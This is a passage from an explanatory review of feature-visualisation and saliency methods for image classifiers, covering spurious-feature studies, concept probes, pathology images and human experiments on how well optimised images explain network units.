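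Their sampler, EnergyDPS, predicts the finished image at each denoising step, computes the gradient of the activation at that prediction, and uses it to nudge the current noisy image. They applied it to features that a sparse autoencoder had found in DINOv3, a large vision network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's output as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Four people and two AI models rated sets of pictures for 100 features from 1 to 4 for how clearly each set showed a shared idea. The people's average ratings were 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO, with roughly similar activations across the three methods.

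This is good evidence that the pictures are easier to read, but weaker evidence that they represent the features correctly, because the features have no known correct descriptions and a strong natural-image prior should make almost any set of pictures easier to describe. Zhou and colleagues tested hidden features, not class scores, although the sampler would work the same way with S_c in place of s.

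### Matching the statistics of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses photographs of the class directly, without an image generator. It looks for an image whose hidden activations have the same distribution as those of the photographs, instead of maximising the class score. For each channel, the method sorts the activations of the new image and those of the photographs, then compares them rank by rank.

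Suppose a channel has activations of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 at three positions in the new image, and 1.0, 0.1 and 0.4 in a photograph. The method matches the values by rank, smallest to smallest, so the targets for the new image are 0.1, 1.0 and 0.4. The positions in the photograph don't matter, so the search is free to arrange the picture. A beak repeated twenty times would give too many high activations in the beak channels, so the method discourages this. Mild penalties on total variation and on the norm remove the remaining noise.

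The table gives three scores for the pictures made from a ResNet50: how often the ResNet50 recognised the intended class, how often CLIP did, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID). CLIP is a separate model that matches images with text. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also matches feature statistics but maximises the class score too.

| Method | Recognised by the ResNet50 | FID | Recognised by CLIP |
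|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

The 58 participants in their study also rated VITAL's pictures higher and described them in words closer to the class name. For one large vision transformer, CLIP recognised 68.2% of VITAL's pictures, compared with 64.8% of real photographs.

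MACO's low figures are surprising because it had earlier done well with other classifiers. The two comparisons used different networks and image sizes (224 pixels here, 512 in the MACO paper), so MACO may be quite sensitive to its settings. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) also found large differences between networks. They used MACO to visualize the six hidden units that contributed most to a prediction. The top-1 accuracy of these images was 92% for a ResNet-50 but 11% for a vision transformer. When they visualized features from a sparse autoencoder instead, the transformer's accuracy rose to 99%. An image may therefore fail because of the choice of unit rather than the prior.

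VITAL's high scores also need some caution, because its main objective for a class never uses the class score. If goose photographs usually contain water, and some hidden channels respond to water, the search will favour images that reproduce those activations, even if the last layer gives them no weight in the goose score. Görgün and colleagues recognise this problem for hidden units, and weight each activation by its relevance to the unit. They tried the same weighting for classes in supplementary experiments. Without this weighting, the picture shows how the network represents photographs of geese, which is not quite the same as what leads it to classify an image as a goose.

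### Separating the network from the prior

The more natural a class appearance image looks, the harder it is to tell which parts come from the network and which from the prior. The 2013 penalty on the image's norm contains no information about feathers, so any feathers in an image made with it must come from the classifier. But if the prior is a diffusion model and the image shows a goose with feathers, feet and a reflection in a pond, the classifier may have contributed only the neck. Fel and colleagues excluded learned priors from their comparison for this reason, and because such priors would certainly score best on measures of naturalness.

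An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that very different images can activate a hidden feature about equally. They guided their sampler with both one hidden feature and CLIP's measure of how well the image fits a fixed text. As they increased the text's influence, the measure of fit rose from 4 to 41 and the pictures changed completely, while the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. In such cases, the prior determines which of the possible images the viewer sees.

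The same thing happens when researchers change the generator. For the class "ostrich", DiffExplainer produced a picture dominated by the legs, while the earlier generator-based method had produced whole ostriches. DiffExplainer's users can also begin the prompt with "A texture of" or "A shape of" to get a picture of one or the other. All of these pictures may show something that raises the class score, but none of them shows that the network responds more strongly to legs than to whole birds, or to textures than to shapes.

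A prior that makes pictures look natural can also hide a network's faults. If a network classifies some static as a goose with 99% confidence, a prior that never produces static will not reveal the error. Fel and colleagues concede that a picture may have to depart from natural image statistics to expose a spurious feature, and that such a picture would score worse on their own measures. Zhou and colleagues likewise warn that their prior could miss unnatural patterns that influence the network's output.

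Researchers could test how much of an image comes from the prior by keeping the generator and its starting noise fixed and replacing the classifier, first with a differently trained one and then with one that has random weights. A pond that still appears with random weights must come from the generator. If the pond appears only with trained classifiers, and also appears under a simple prior such as total variation, the networks probably respond to water.

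## What have the two methods shown about the features networks learn?

Researchers have drawn many conclusions from optimised pictures and heatmaps about what networks use to recognise objects, but they have tested only some of them on photographs. One such conclusion would be that a network uses water to recognise geese because water keeps appearing in its optimised pictures of geese.

### Repeated parts in the 2013 pictures

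The class appearance images from Simonyan and colleagues for goose, dalmatian and limousine don't look like photographs of single objects. The goose image contains several necks and bodies, the dalmatian image is mostly spotted coat with scattered faces, and the limousine image has overlapping pieces of long car body.

A class score that adds up evidence over positions would produce repeated parts in a class appearance image. Suppose a classifier has detectors for a goose's neck at four separate positions and adds their responses. Drawing a neck of contrast a at one position raises the score by a, and with λ = 0.5 the norm penalty subtracts 0.5a². The best contrast is 1, for a net gain of 0.5. This holds at each position, so the search produces four necks and reaches an objective of 2. If the classifier used only the largest of the four responses, a second neck would add nothing to the score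 but increase the penalty by 0.5, so the search would produce just one.

The 2013 network combines both operations. Its max-pooling layers keep the largest response in each small neighbourhood, and its fully connected layers take weighted sums over the whole grid. The pictures suggest that its goose score keeps rising as more goose parts appear and drops little when their arrangement is impossible. Training did little to correct this, since flocks are also labelled "goose" and no training photograph shows a goose with three necks. Blanking out random parts of the training images may have added to the effect, because the network had to recognise a goose from the parts that were left.

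Simonyan and colleagues did not test any of this on photographs. One easy test would be to paste a second goose into a picture, or cut one goose into pieces and rearrange them, and then see what happens to the score.

### Dumbbells with arms attached

In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and optimised images for the class "dumbbell", requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated. The resulting images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers concluded that the network had not fully separated the dumbbell from the person lifting it, and suggested that it might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm.

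That last suggestion was only a guess, and someone could have checked it by looking through the training photographs. The pictures also don't show how an arm affects the dumbbell score. An arm might raise the score wherever it appears, so the network could label a bare arm "dumbbell". It might raise the score only when the hand grips a bar. Or it might add so little that dumbbells on a rack score almost as high. Mordvintsev and colleagues reported no test on photographs, so the case illustrates a suspicion rather than a finding.

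### Testing a suspected feature on photographs

Turning such a suspicion into evidence takes four steps:

1. State the suspected feature and a prediction that could fail, such as "an arm raises the dumbbell score even when there is no dumbbell".
2. Find or make photographs with both the object and the feature, with only one of them, and with neither.
3. Record the class score for each photograph, along with the scores of the main rival classes and the final label.
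4. Compare the averages, and repeat the comparison with an irrelevant change of the same size.

Suppose the average dumbbell scores come out like this:

| | With an arm | Without an arm |
|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell | 14 | 11 |
| No dumbbell | 6 | 2 |

The arm adds 3 to the score when there is a dumbbell and 4 when there isn't, so the prediction holds. But if the barbell score rises by the same amounts, the arm only helps the network tell gym equipment from other things, not dumbbells from barbells. Another class may also score higher than 6, so the label matters as well.

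Editing the arm out of a photograph changes nothing else in the scene, but it can leave a seam or an outline. Photographs that already lack the arm look natural, but they may differ in other ways too, such as the lighting or the room. A result that holds for both kinds of photograph is much more convincing than a result from either kind alone.

### Pictures from robust classifiers

The dumbbell pictures needed a prior to be recognisable. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, did without one by changing how the network was trained. They trained one ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and another adversarially, on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes such as dogs, birds and insects. They then searched for images that maximised the activation of single units in the penultimate layer, just below the class scores. The search started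 from noise or random photographs and used no penalty, blur or random shifts.

With the ordinary network, the result often looked much like the starting image or contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out. With the robust network, recognisable features appeared, and a given unit produced the same feature from every starting image. Engstrom and colleagues also found that the test photographs that activated a unit most contained the feature in its optimised picture. This is a useful check, but photographs that share one feature usually share others, so it doesn't prove which one the unit responds to.

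*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to class scores. It generated and altered images by following the gradient of a robust classifier's class scores, without a separate image generator. The classifier was trained only to classify, so whatever it contributed to these images must have come from that training.

Adversarial training is a prior too, as Engstrom and colleagues say in their title, so these pictures are not free of one. It acts on the features the network learns rather than on the picture, which means the pictures describe the robust network and not the ordinary one.

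Another of their experiments is more informative about ordinary networks. They took two unrelated photographs and altered the first until its penultimate-layer outputs nearly matched those of the second. In the ordinary network, a barely visible change was enough, so two pictures with nothing visibly in common produced almost the same outputs at that layer. In the robust network, a close match required changes far larger than those it had learned to withstand, and the altered picture came to resemble the second photograph.

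This suggests that ordinary networks respond to patterns that people don't notice, but it doesn't show that they ignore beaks and feathers. A search over pixel values favours whatever raises the score most for the smallest change. If a faint ripple adds 5 to the score for a change of norm 1, and a beak adds 5 for a change of norm 10, the search will add the ripple first, even if many real photographs show beaks and none contain the ripple. Researchers have to test ordinary networks on photographs to find out whether they also use the visible features.

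### Spurious features in ImageNet

A spurious feature is something that tends to appear with a class in the training images but isn't part of that class. Two large searches for such features in ImageNet used a robust network to produce the pictures, then tested ordinary networks on photographs.

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) picked, for each class, the five penultimate-layer units of a robust ResNet-50 that contributed most, on average, to the class score. For each unit, crowd workers saw the five photographs that activated it most, a heatmap of where it responded in each, and a version of each photograph optimised to activate it more. The heatmaps were activation maps, not input gradients, and they weren't always enough to identify the feature. One covered both a cougar and some wires, and only the optimised version showed that the unit responded to the wires.

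Five workers judged each unit, and a majority of them called 160 of the 1,160 units spurious. These units belonged to 93 of the 232 classes in the study. The researchers chose the classes partly because networks did especially well or badly on them, so the proportion may differ for ImageNet as a whole. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt), all five units were spurious.

They then added random noise to the regions where a unit responded, which avoided leaving holes in the photographs, and measured the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50. The most striking result was for the class "drake", a male duck, which the network classified with 95.4% accuracy without noise. Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to the drake's head or another part of its body lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points.

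Water usually covers more of a photograph than a duck's head does, so it also receives more noise. Singla and Feizi repeated the comparison with similar total amounts of noise and found similar trends. This is good evidence that the network needs something in the water region to recognise a drake. But the network might also mistake noisy water for something else, and the experiment doesn't show whether water alone would be enough to produce the label. Across all the classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the objects.

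Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, tested whether the feature alone is enough. They call a spurious feature harmful if a photograph that contains it, but not the object, still gets the class's label. To find candidates, they used the fact that a class score is a weighted sum of the penultimate outputs plus a constant. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of these weighted outputs that vary most among a class's training photographs, and the score then becomes

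S_c(I) = Σ_l α_l(I) + constant

where α_l(I) is the contribution of combination l. For "hummingbird", one of the combinations corresponds to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training photographs. When the researchers started from a plain grey image and maximised this α_l in a robust network, they got a feeder and no hummingbird.

A person looked at ten combinations for each class, together with the training photographs with the highest α_l and Grad-CAM maps showing where the response came from. Reviewing all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

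Neuhaus and colleagues then ranked nine million photographs by α_l and looked for ones that showed the feature without the object. A robust network and three ordinary ones all labelled feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". The networks also labelled some fountains "fireboat" because of the jet of water.

An empty feeder labelled "hummingbird" is limited evidence, because "bird feeder" is not one of the 1,000 labels. The network has to give some wrong answer, and "hummingbird" is an understandable one. The fountains are stronger evidence because "fountain" is a label. So are the photographs of bees on a feeder, which all four networks labelled "hummingbird" even though "bee" is a label.

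To compare networks, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. They used AUC to measure how well a network's class probability separates photographs of the feature from photographs of the class. For hummingbirds, AUC is the chance that a random photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher hummingbird probability than a random photograph of a feeder. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the average over the 100 classes for some of the networks. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with separate labels for feeders, flags and eucalyptus.

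| Network | Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet | AUC | AUC after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

The fix in the last column removes the positive contributions of the spurious combinations from the class score:

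S_c(I) − Σ_l max(α_l(I), 0), with l running over the spurious combinations

In the robust network, this raised the AUC considerably and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, which is further evidence that the combinations are responsible for the dependence on feeders and graffiti. In the other networks, the researchers had to look for a direction that matched each combination, and the gains were much smaller.

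The AUC values don't indicate how often such mistakes happen in practice. A photograph entered the collection only if at least two of four networks mislabeled it, and the robust ResNet50 was one of the four. That network also supplied the ranking, which probably explains part of its low score.

Even so, this is the best evidence so far that optimised pictures can reveal something about ordinary networks. The pictures came from a robust network, but the features in them misled ordinary networks on real photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues reasonably attribute these mistakes to the training images, since networks with quite different designs made the same ones.

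### Background in concept directions

Optimised pictures can also reveal mistakes in how researchers interpret a network. To find out how a network represents cars, a researcher can record a hidden layer's activations for photographs with and without cars, then fit a linear classifier, or probe, that separates the two groups. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, which researchers often treat as the network's concept of a car.

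Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fitted such directions in a ResNet50 for 148 kinds of object and optimised pictures to match them. The pictures contained a lot of background, such as roads around the cars, water around the boats, and grass or hay around the horses. They contained less when the researchers fitted the directions to outlines of the objects instead of labels for whole photographs.

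They tested this suspicion on photographs. For each kind of object, they collected photographs that the probe had wrongly accepted, such as streets without cars for the car probe, and trained a second probe to separate these from other photographs without the object. The second car probe was trained without any photographs of cars, yet it detected cars almost as accurately as the first. Averaged over all the objects, the second probes were right 74% of the time and the first probes 81%, where guessing gives 50%.

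The two directions for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. At that value, about 38% of the first direction's squared length lies along the second (0.62² ≈ 0.38). When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted this shared part from the car direction, the new picture showed far less road and vegetation. Some of the overlap may not be background, though, since a car probe could also misclassify vans and trucks as cars.

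The probe mixes cars and roads because both help it sort the photographs, but the network may well represent them separately. The study therefore shows that a researcher who trusts a probe's accuracy can easily mislabel a direction, but it doesn't show that ResNet50 relies on roads to classify cars.

### Tissue and tumours under the microscope

Judging a class appearance image of a tumour takes a specialist, unlike checking a picture of a goose. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) asked four pathologists, one of them board-certified, to judge such images for a vision transformer called UNI. They kept UNI's weights fixed and trained only an added final layer that produces the class scores.

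One version of the classifier sorted small patches of bowel tissue into nine classes, such as fat, muscle and tumour, with an accuracy of 92%. Another sorted patches from tumours into eleven types of cancer, with an accuracy of 86%. To make the class appearance images, the researchers started from random images and adjusted their Fourier waves over 8,192 steps to maximise the class score. The pathologists then independently labelled real and synthetic patches, and could mark a patch as uncertain.

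Fleiss' kappa measures how much several people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P is the share of pairs of labels that agree, and P_e is the share that would agree by chance. For the nine tissues, κ fell from 0.75 on real patches to 0.31 on class appearance images. If the pathologists had used all nine labels equally often, these values would mean two of them agreed about 78% of the time on real patches and about 39% of the time on class appearance images.

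Some tissues remained easy to recognise. The fat pictures had large empty bubbles with thin walls, the lymphocyte pictures had densely packed small nuclei, and the tumour pictures had crowded, irregular glands. Most of the confusion was between muscle and the connective tissue around a tumour. Both stain pink and contain long, thin cells, so they also look fairly similar in real tissue.

The pathologists found the cancers much harder to identify. The pictures for tumours that grow from glands in the colon, lung and prostate all looked similarly glandular, and the pathologists could hardly tell colon cancer from rectal cancer. They also confused less closely related cancers, mistaking breast cancer for kidney cancer and lymphoma for sarcoma. Grouping all the gland-forming cancers into one class helped somewhat, but agreement remained well below that on real patches.

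Gustav and colleagues attribute the overlap between similar cancers to the cancers themselves, because the pathologists also agreed less when sorting real patches by cancer type than when sorting real bowel patches into the nine bowel classes. This is probably part of the explanation, but the classifier separated the eleven cancers with 86% accuracy, so it must be using differences that the pathologists couldn't find in its class appearance images. These could be subtle features of the tissue or differences in staining between hospitals. The researchers had standardised the colours of the bowel patches but not those of the cancer patches.

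They also made activation atlases, which arrange pictures on a grid so that similar internal activations lie close together. Each picture reproduces the average activation of a group of real patches instead of maximizing one class score. For the nine tissues, agreement on these pictures was 0.58, compared with 0.31 for class appearance images. Agreement was 0.82 for a few broad groups of cancer, but only 0.11 for the eleven separate types. The higher figure for tissues may mean that pictures of typical activations are easier to read than pictures of extreme ones, though the two sets of pictures also differed in other ways.

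All the class appearance images for a task came from a single trained classifier, and the researchers left for future work the question of whether different starting images give the same results. They describe the pictures as exploratory summaries, which seems right. Kappa measures only how much pathologists agree about what they see in a picture, so a high value doesn't show that the classifier uses that feature. Someone could test the staining explanation by recolouring real patches from one hospital to match another's, leaving the cells unchanged, and measuring how much the scores for colon and rectal cancer change.

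## Do class appearance images describe how the network handles photographs?

A class appearance image can get a very high class score and still be hard to recognise, as the pathologists found. The score doesn't show how the network computed it. If an optimised image of a goose and a photograph of one get the same score but activate different hidden units, the optimised image is poor evidence of how the network recognises geese in photographs.

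### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared how Inception-V1 (also known as GoogLeNet) processes class appearance images and photographs. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten class appearance images for each with the Fourier method of 2017. They ran these images and ImageNet photographs through the network, left out the photographs it misclassified, and recorded the activations throughout its 138 layers and sublayers.

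For pairs of images, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations in each layer. It is 1 if the activations come in the same order from weakest to strongest in both images, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Any two photographs have something in common, so raw correlations are hard to judge. The researchers therefore rescaled them:

similarity = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

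Here r_opt is the average correlation between class appearance images and photographs of the same class, r_same is the average between photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. The similarity is 1 if class appearance images correlate with photographs of their class as strongly as those photographs correlate with each other, and 0 if they correlate only as strongly as photographs of other classes do. If r_same is 0.30, r_diff is 0.20 and r_opt is 0.22, the similarity is 0.2.

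For about the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity stayed near 0, meaning that a photograph of a cat would be about as similar to an image optimised for the cat class as to a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some rise there is expected, because the search adjusts the image until the top of the network responds strongly for the class. Two other measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how networks process photographs.

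### Does a low similarity matter?

Differences in the lowest layers could be harmless. Those layers respond to edges and colours, and an image with unnatural colours can still show the correct beak. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but they expect a good image to activate the right units in the middle and upper layers, which earlier work describes as responding to parts of objects. The scale is also less informative in layers where photographs of the same class are hardly more alike than photographs of different classes, which is likely near the input. The researchers left out the few layers where r_same and r_diff differed by less than 0.01.

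Another possible explanation is that any unfamiliar picture would get a low similarity. To test this, they recalculated r_same and r_diff with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the same classes, which networks find harder to classify, and NINCO has only photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same class from either collection were still much more alike than an optimised image and an ImageNet photograph of its class.

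This control is weaker than it looks because it compares one unfamiliar photograph with another from the same collection, whereas the original test compares a synthetic picture with a photograph. A closer control would compare photographs of geese with drawings of geese. If the drawings also had a similarity near 0, the check would mostly measure the difference between photographs and other pictures.

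Layout may matter too. In the largest layer, the correlation used 802,816 values, one for each filter at each position, so it depends on where a feature appears as well as whether it appears. Photographs of a class often share a layout, with the object near the middle and perhaps sky above it, while a class appearance image may have five beaks scattered across the frame. Such an image could activate the right filters in the wrong places and get a low similarity. Averaging each filter's activations over all positions before comparing them would show how much of the gap is due to layout.

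The check therefore gives good evidence that Inception-V1 processes these images differently from photographs, but weaker evidence that the images show the wrong features. Geirhos and colleagues also note that other networks could give different results. Görgün and colleagues found a similar problem in a ResNet50, using pictures of five dog breeds. In a two-dimensional map of the activations just below the class scores, photographs formed one cluster per breed, while the Fourier pictures of all five breeds fell on a single point far from every cluster. Such maps can distort distances, but the network's labels also suggest that the problem is real. The network classified a MACO picture of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" second at 20%.

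Görgün and colleagues' own pictures fell near the centres of the right clusters, partly because VITAL is designed to match the hidden activations of real photographs. Passing a similarity check also doesn't prove that an image is a good explanation. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, every training photograph of a cow shows grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass the check for this unit without revealing that the cow is irrelevant.

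### Two functions with the same extremes

Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit on what even a perfect search can guarantee, though a better search might produce images that the network treats like photographs. They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image into a number between 0 and 1. The viewer gets the images where f is largest and smallest, along with both values, which is more information than a class appearance image usually provides. The viewer then uses some rule to predict f for other images.

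A guess halfway between the two extremes is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any rule and any pair of extremes, some network with exactly those extremes makes the rule wrong by at least half the range on some image.

Two small functions are enough to see why. Let x be the fraction of a goose's neck that is visible in a picture, and take

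A = max(0, 2x − 1)

B = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x)

| Visible fraction of the neck | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each function needs only one ReLU. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so the optimised images could be the same for both, with the whole neck in one and no neck in the other. But when half the neck is visible, A is 0 and B is 1. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 either way, and a guess of 0.8 is wrong by 0.8 if the unit computes A. The viewer can't even tell whether the response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. (A is also 0 everywhere below x = 0.5, and B is 1 everywhere above it, but giving the flat stretches a slight slope would make the extremes unique and barely change the other values.)

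### When prediction is possible

Knowing more about the function could help with prediction, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis for increasingly simple kinds of function. In the table, "No" means that no rule can guarantee a good prediction from the two extremes.

| What the viewer knows about f | Can they predict its value, even roughly? | Can they tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
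|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise its average loss | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is made of linear pieces, like a ReLU network | No | No |
| It is monotonic (it never falls, or never rises, as the inputs increase) | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
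| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A model's maker can use this freedom to alter its class appearance images without changing how it behaves on photographs.

The failure is milder for a convex function, which can't rise above the straight line between its extremes, so the unavoidable error is a quarter of the range instead of half. The maximum rate of change also matters because it limits how sharply the function can bend. If f rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 and can't change faster than 1 per unit of distance, it has to be a straight line. With a maximum rate of 2, both A and B are possible again.

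The failure for linear functions with several inputs is surprising, because an earlier section showed that a linear classifier's class appearance image reproduces its weights. Suppose there are two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and two functions, S = x₁ and S = 1 − x₂. Both functions have a maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. If pixel values could go below zero, adding the 2013 norm penalty with λ = 0.5 would distinguish the functions, because the search would end at (1, 0) for the first and (0, −1) for the second. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty can make linear functions predictable. With a deep network, though, even a penalised search only shows how the function behaves near the image where the search stops.

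The theorem is no reason to prefer photographs to optimised images. The same kind of proof works for photographs, because two functions can agree on the ten photographs that excite a unit most and still differ on the eleventh. The theorem is also about the largest error over all possible images, including static that nobody would show the network. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn, but they leave open how often it does. To find out how misleading the images are in practice, researchers have to test them on people.

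### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

If optimised images describe a unit well, someone who has studied them should be able to predict how the unit responds to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with hidden units of Inception-V1. In each trial, participants saw one photograph that excited the unit strongly and one that excited it very little, and had to pick the one that excited it strongly. To help them choose, participants also saw nine reference images that excited the unit strongly and nine that excited it least, which were either optimised images made with the Fourier method or photographs from ImageNet.

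The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. The gap remained when they saw only one strongly exciting image (about 65% against 73%). People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than others. Units chosen for their clear pictures gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference wasn't significant.

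Optimised images clearly helped participants, but a much simpler explanation, the photographs that most activate the unit, helped more. One objection is that the test pictures were also photographs, which gives photographs an advantage as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how a network handles natural images. That is a good answer if the question is which references are more useful, but it doesn't show what the participants understood. If a unit responds to dogs' ears, its top photographs will all show dogs. A participant can then pick the photograph of a dog without realising that the ears matter.

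### Covering part of a photograph

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued in 2017 that optimising images separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely occur alongside them. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim with 323 crowd workers. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a grey or coloured square of 90 by 90 pixels covering a different part, and chose the copy that would excite the unit more. Because both copies showed the same scene, participants could not choose between them by matching the general subject.

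Participants were right about 67% of the time with optimised images and 60% of the time with no references. They were right 66–67% of the time with photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most. Someone who knew nothing about the unit would have been right 63% of the time by always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object.

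The occlusion test gave no sign that optimised images give a better grasp of causes. But photographs no longer did better either, even though the researchers had replicated the earlier result with online participants. This suggests that part of their advantage in the first test came from matching general subjects. The occlusion test may also not be sensitive enough to separate the methods. Two of the researchers took it and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, and even blurred photographs that marked the important patch made no difference.

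Both experiments used hidden units. The earlier study of MACO pictures with 174 people, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also describes, applied the same test to class scores. Görgün and colleagues followed the same protocol with 42 people and four randomly chosen classes. Participants were right 100% of the time with VITAL, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with the Fourier method. These percentages are consistent with each person giving one answer per method. If so, participants gave three more correct answers with VITAL than with MACO, and one more with MACO than with the Fourier method.

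High accuracy on a class score is also easier to achieve without learning anything about the network. A viewer who recognises a goose in the picture can choose the photograph that shows more of the goose. A useful control would show another group only the word "goose". If that group did just as well, the picture would have helped viewers identify the class but not understand how the network recognises it.

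### Other networks and less extreme photographs

The Fourier method's settings had been tuned mainly on Inception-V1, so other networks could have given different results. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph test on nine networks, covering 767 units and more than 130,000 responses. Photographs helped more than optimised images for every network, with accuracies of around 80%. Adversarial training made a ResNet-50's optimised images significantly more helpful, though photographs still helped far more. This improvement supports the earlier finding that robust networks give clearer pictures. More accurate networks tended to have less helpful optimised images.

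The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. The test photographs had been the ones that excited a unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Now they came from around the 99th percentile, so the strong one still excited the unit more than almost every other photograph. Accuracy dropped nearly to chance with optimised images as references, and it also dropped sharply with photographs. The functions A and B suggest how this can happen, since knowing what excites a unit most may not help with a picture that excites it somewhat less.

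Newer networks do not seem easier to understand. Colin and Goetschalckx (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked 377 people to predict where in a new image a feature would respond and to describe what it represents. They compared two vision transformers trained on labels with four general-purpose ones, including CLIP and DINOv3. The general-purpose networks mostly had less interpretable features than label-trained networks of the same size, and interpretability did not correlate with performance on any task they examined. They did not compare optimised images with photographs, so their results concern the features rather than the method of displaying them.

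### Worst cases and typical cases

An accuracy of 82% is consistent with the proof that reliable prediction is impossible, because the theorem only rules out a guarantee. A viewer's way of reading the images can work for many of the units that training produces and still fail on others with the same extremes. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, the viewer has no known way of telling in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. Being right most of the time may be good enough for someone browsing hundreds of units for ideas, but it isn't enough for someone who has to establish whether one particular medical classifier relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray.

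The theory also suggests that units closer to linear functions should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1, using the human scores from the 2023 experiment. They started the search from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between the first steps. People predicted units more accurately when the gradient turned less, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and accuracy. But accuracy was unrelated to how far the whole search strayed from a straight line (0.02). They regard the result as preliminary, and it is too weak for a viewer to judge from it which individual pictures to trust.

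Their advice is to use optimised images for exploration, not confirmation, and always to combine them with other methods, such as looking at photographs that excite the same unit. The experiments with people support this advice better than the theorem does, because they show that the images carry real but limited information about trained networks. Neuhaus and colleagues' work on hummingbirds is a good example. An optimised image suggested that bird feeders mattered, and photographs then confirmed it.

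## Do saliency maps help people find faults in a classifier?

Suppose a classifier that detects arthritis in knee X-rays relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its films. It may do well on test images from the same hospital, so its accuracy won't reveal the fault, but a saliency map might reveal it by highlighting the tag. To find out how often this works, researchers have built classifiers with known faults and checked whether the maps show the faults, or whether people can find them by looking at the maps.

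### Classifiers with planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested four kinds of fault. For one of these, a spurious background, they pasted every bird in a set of photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network also sorted empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

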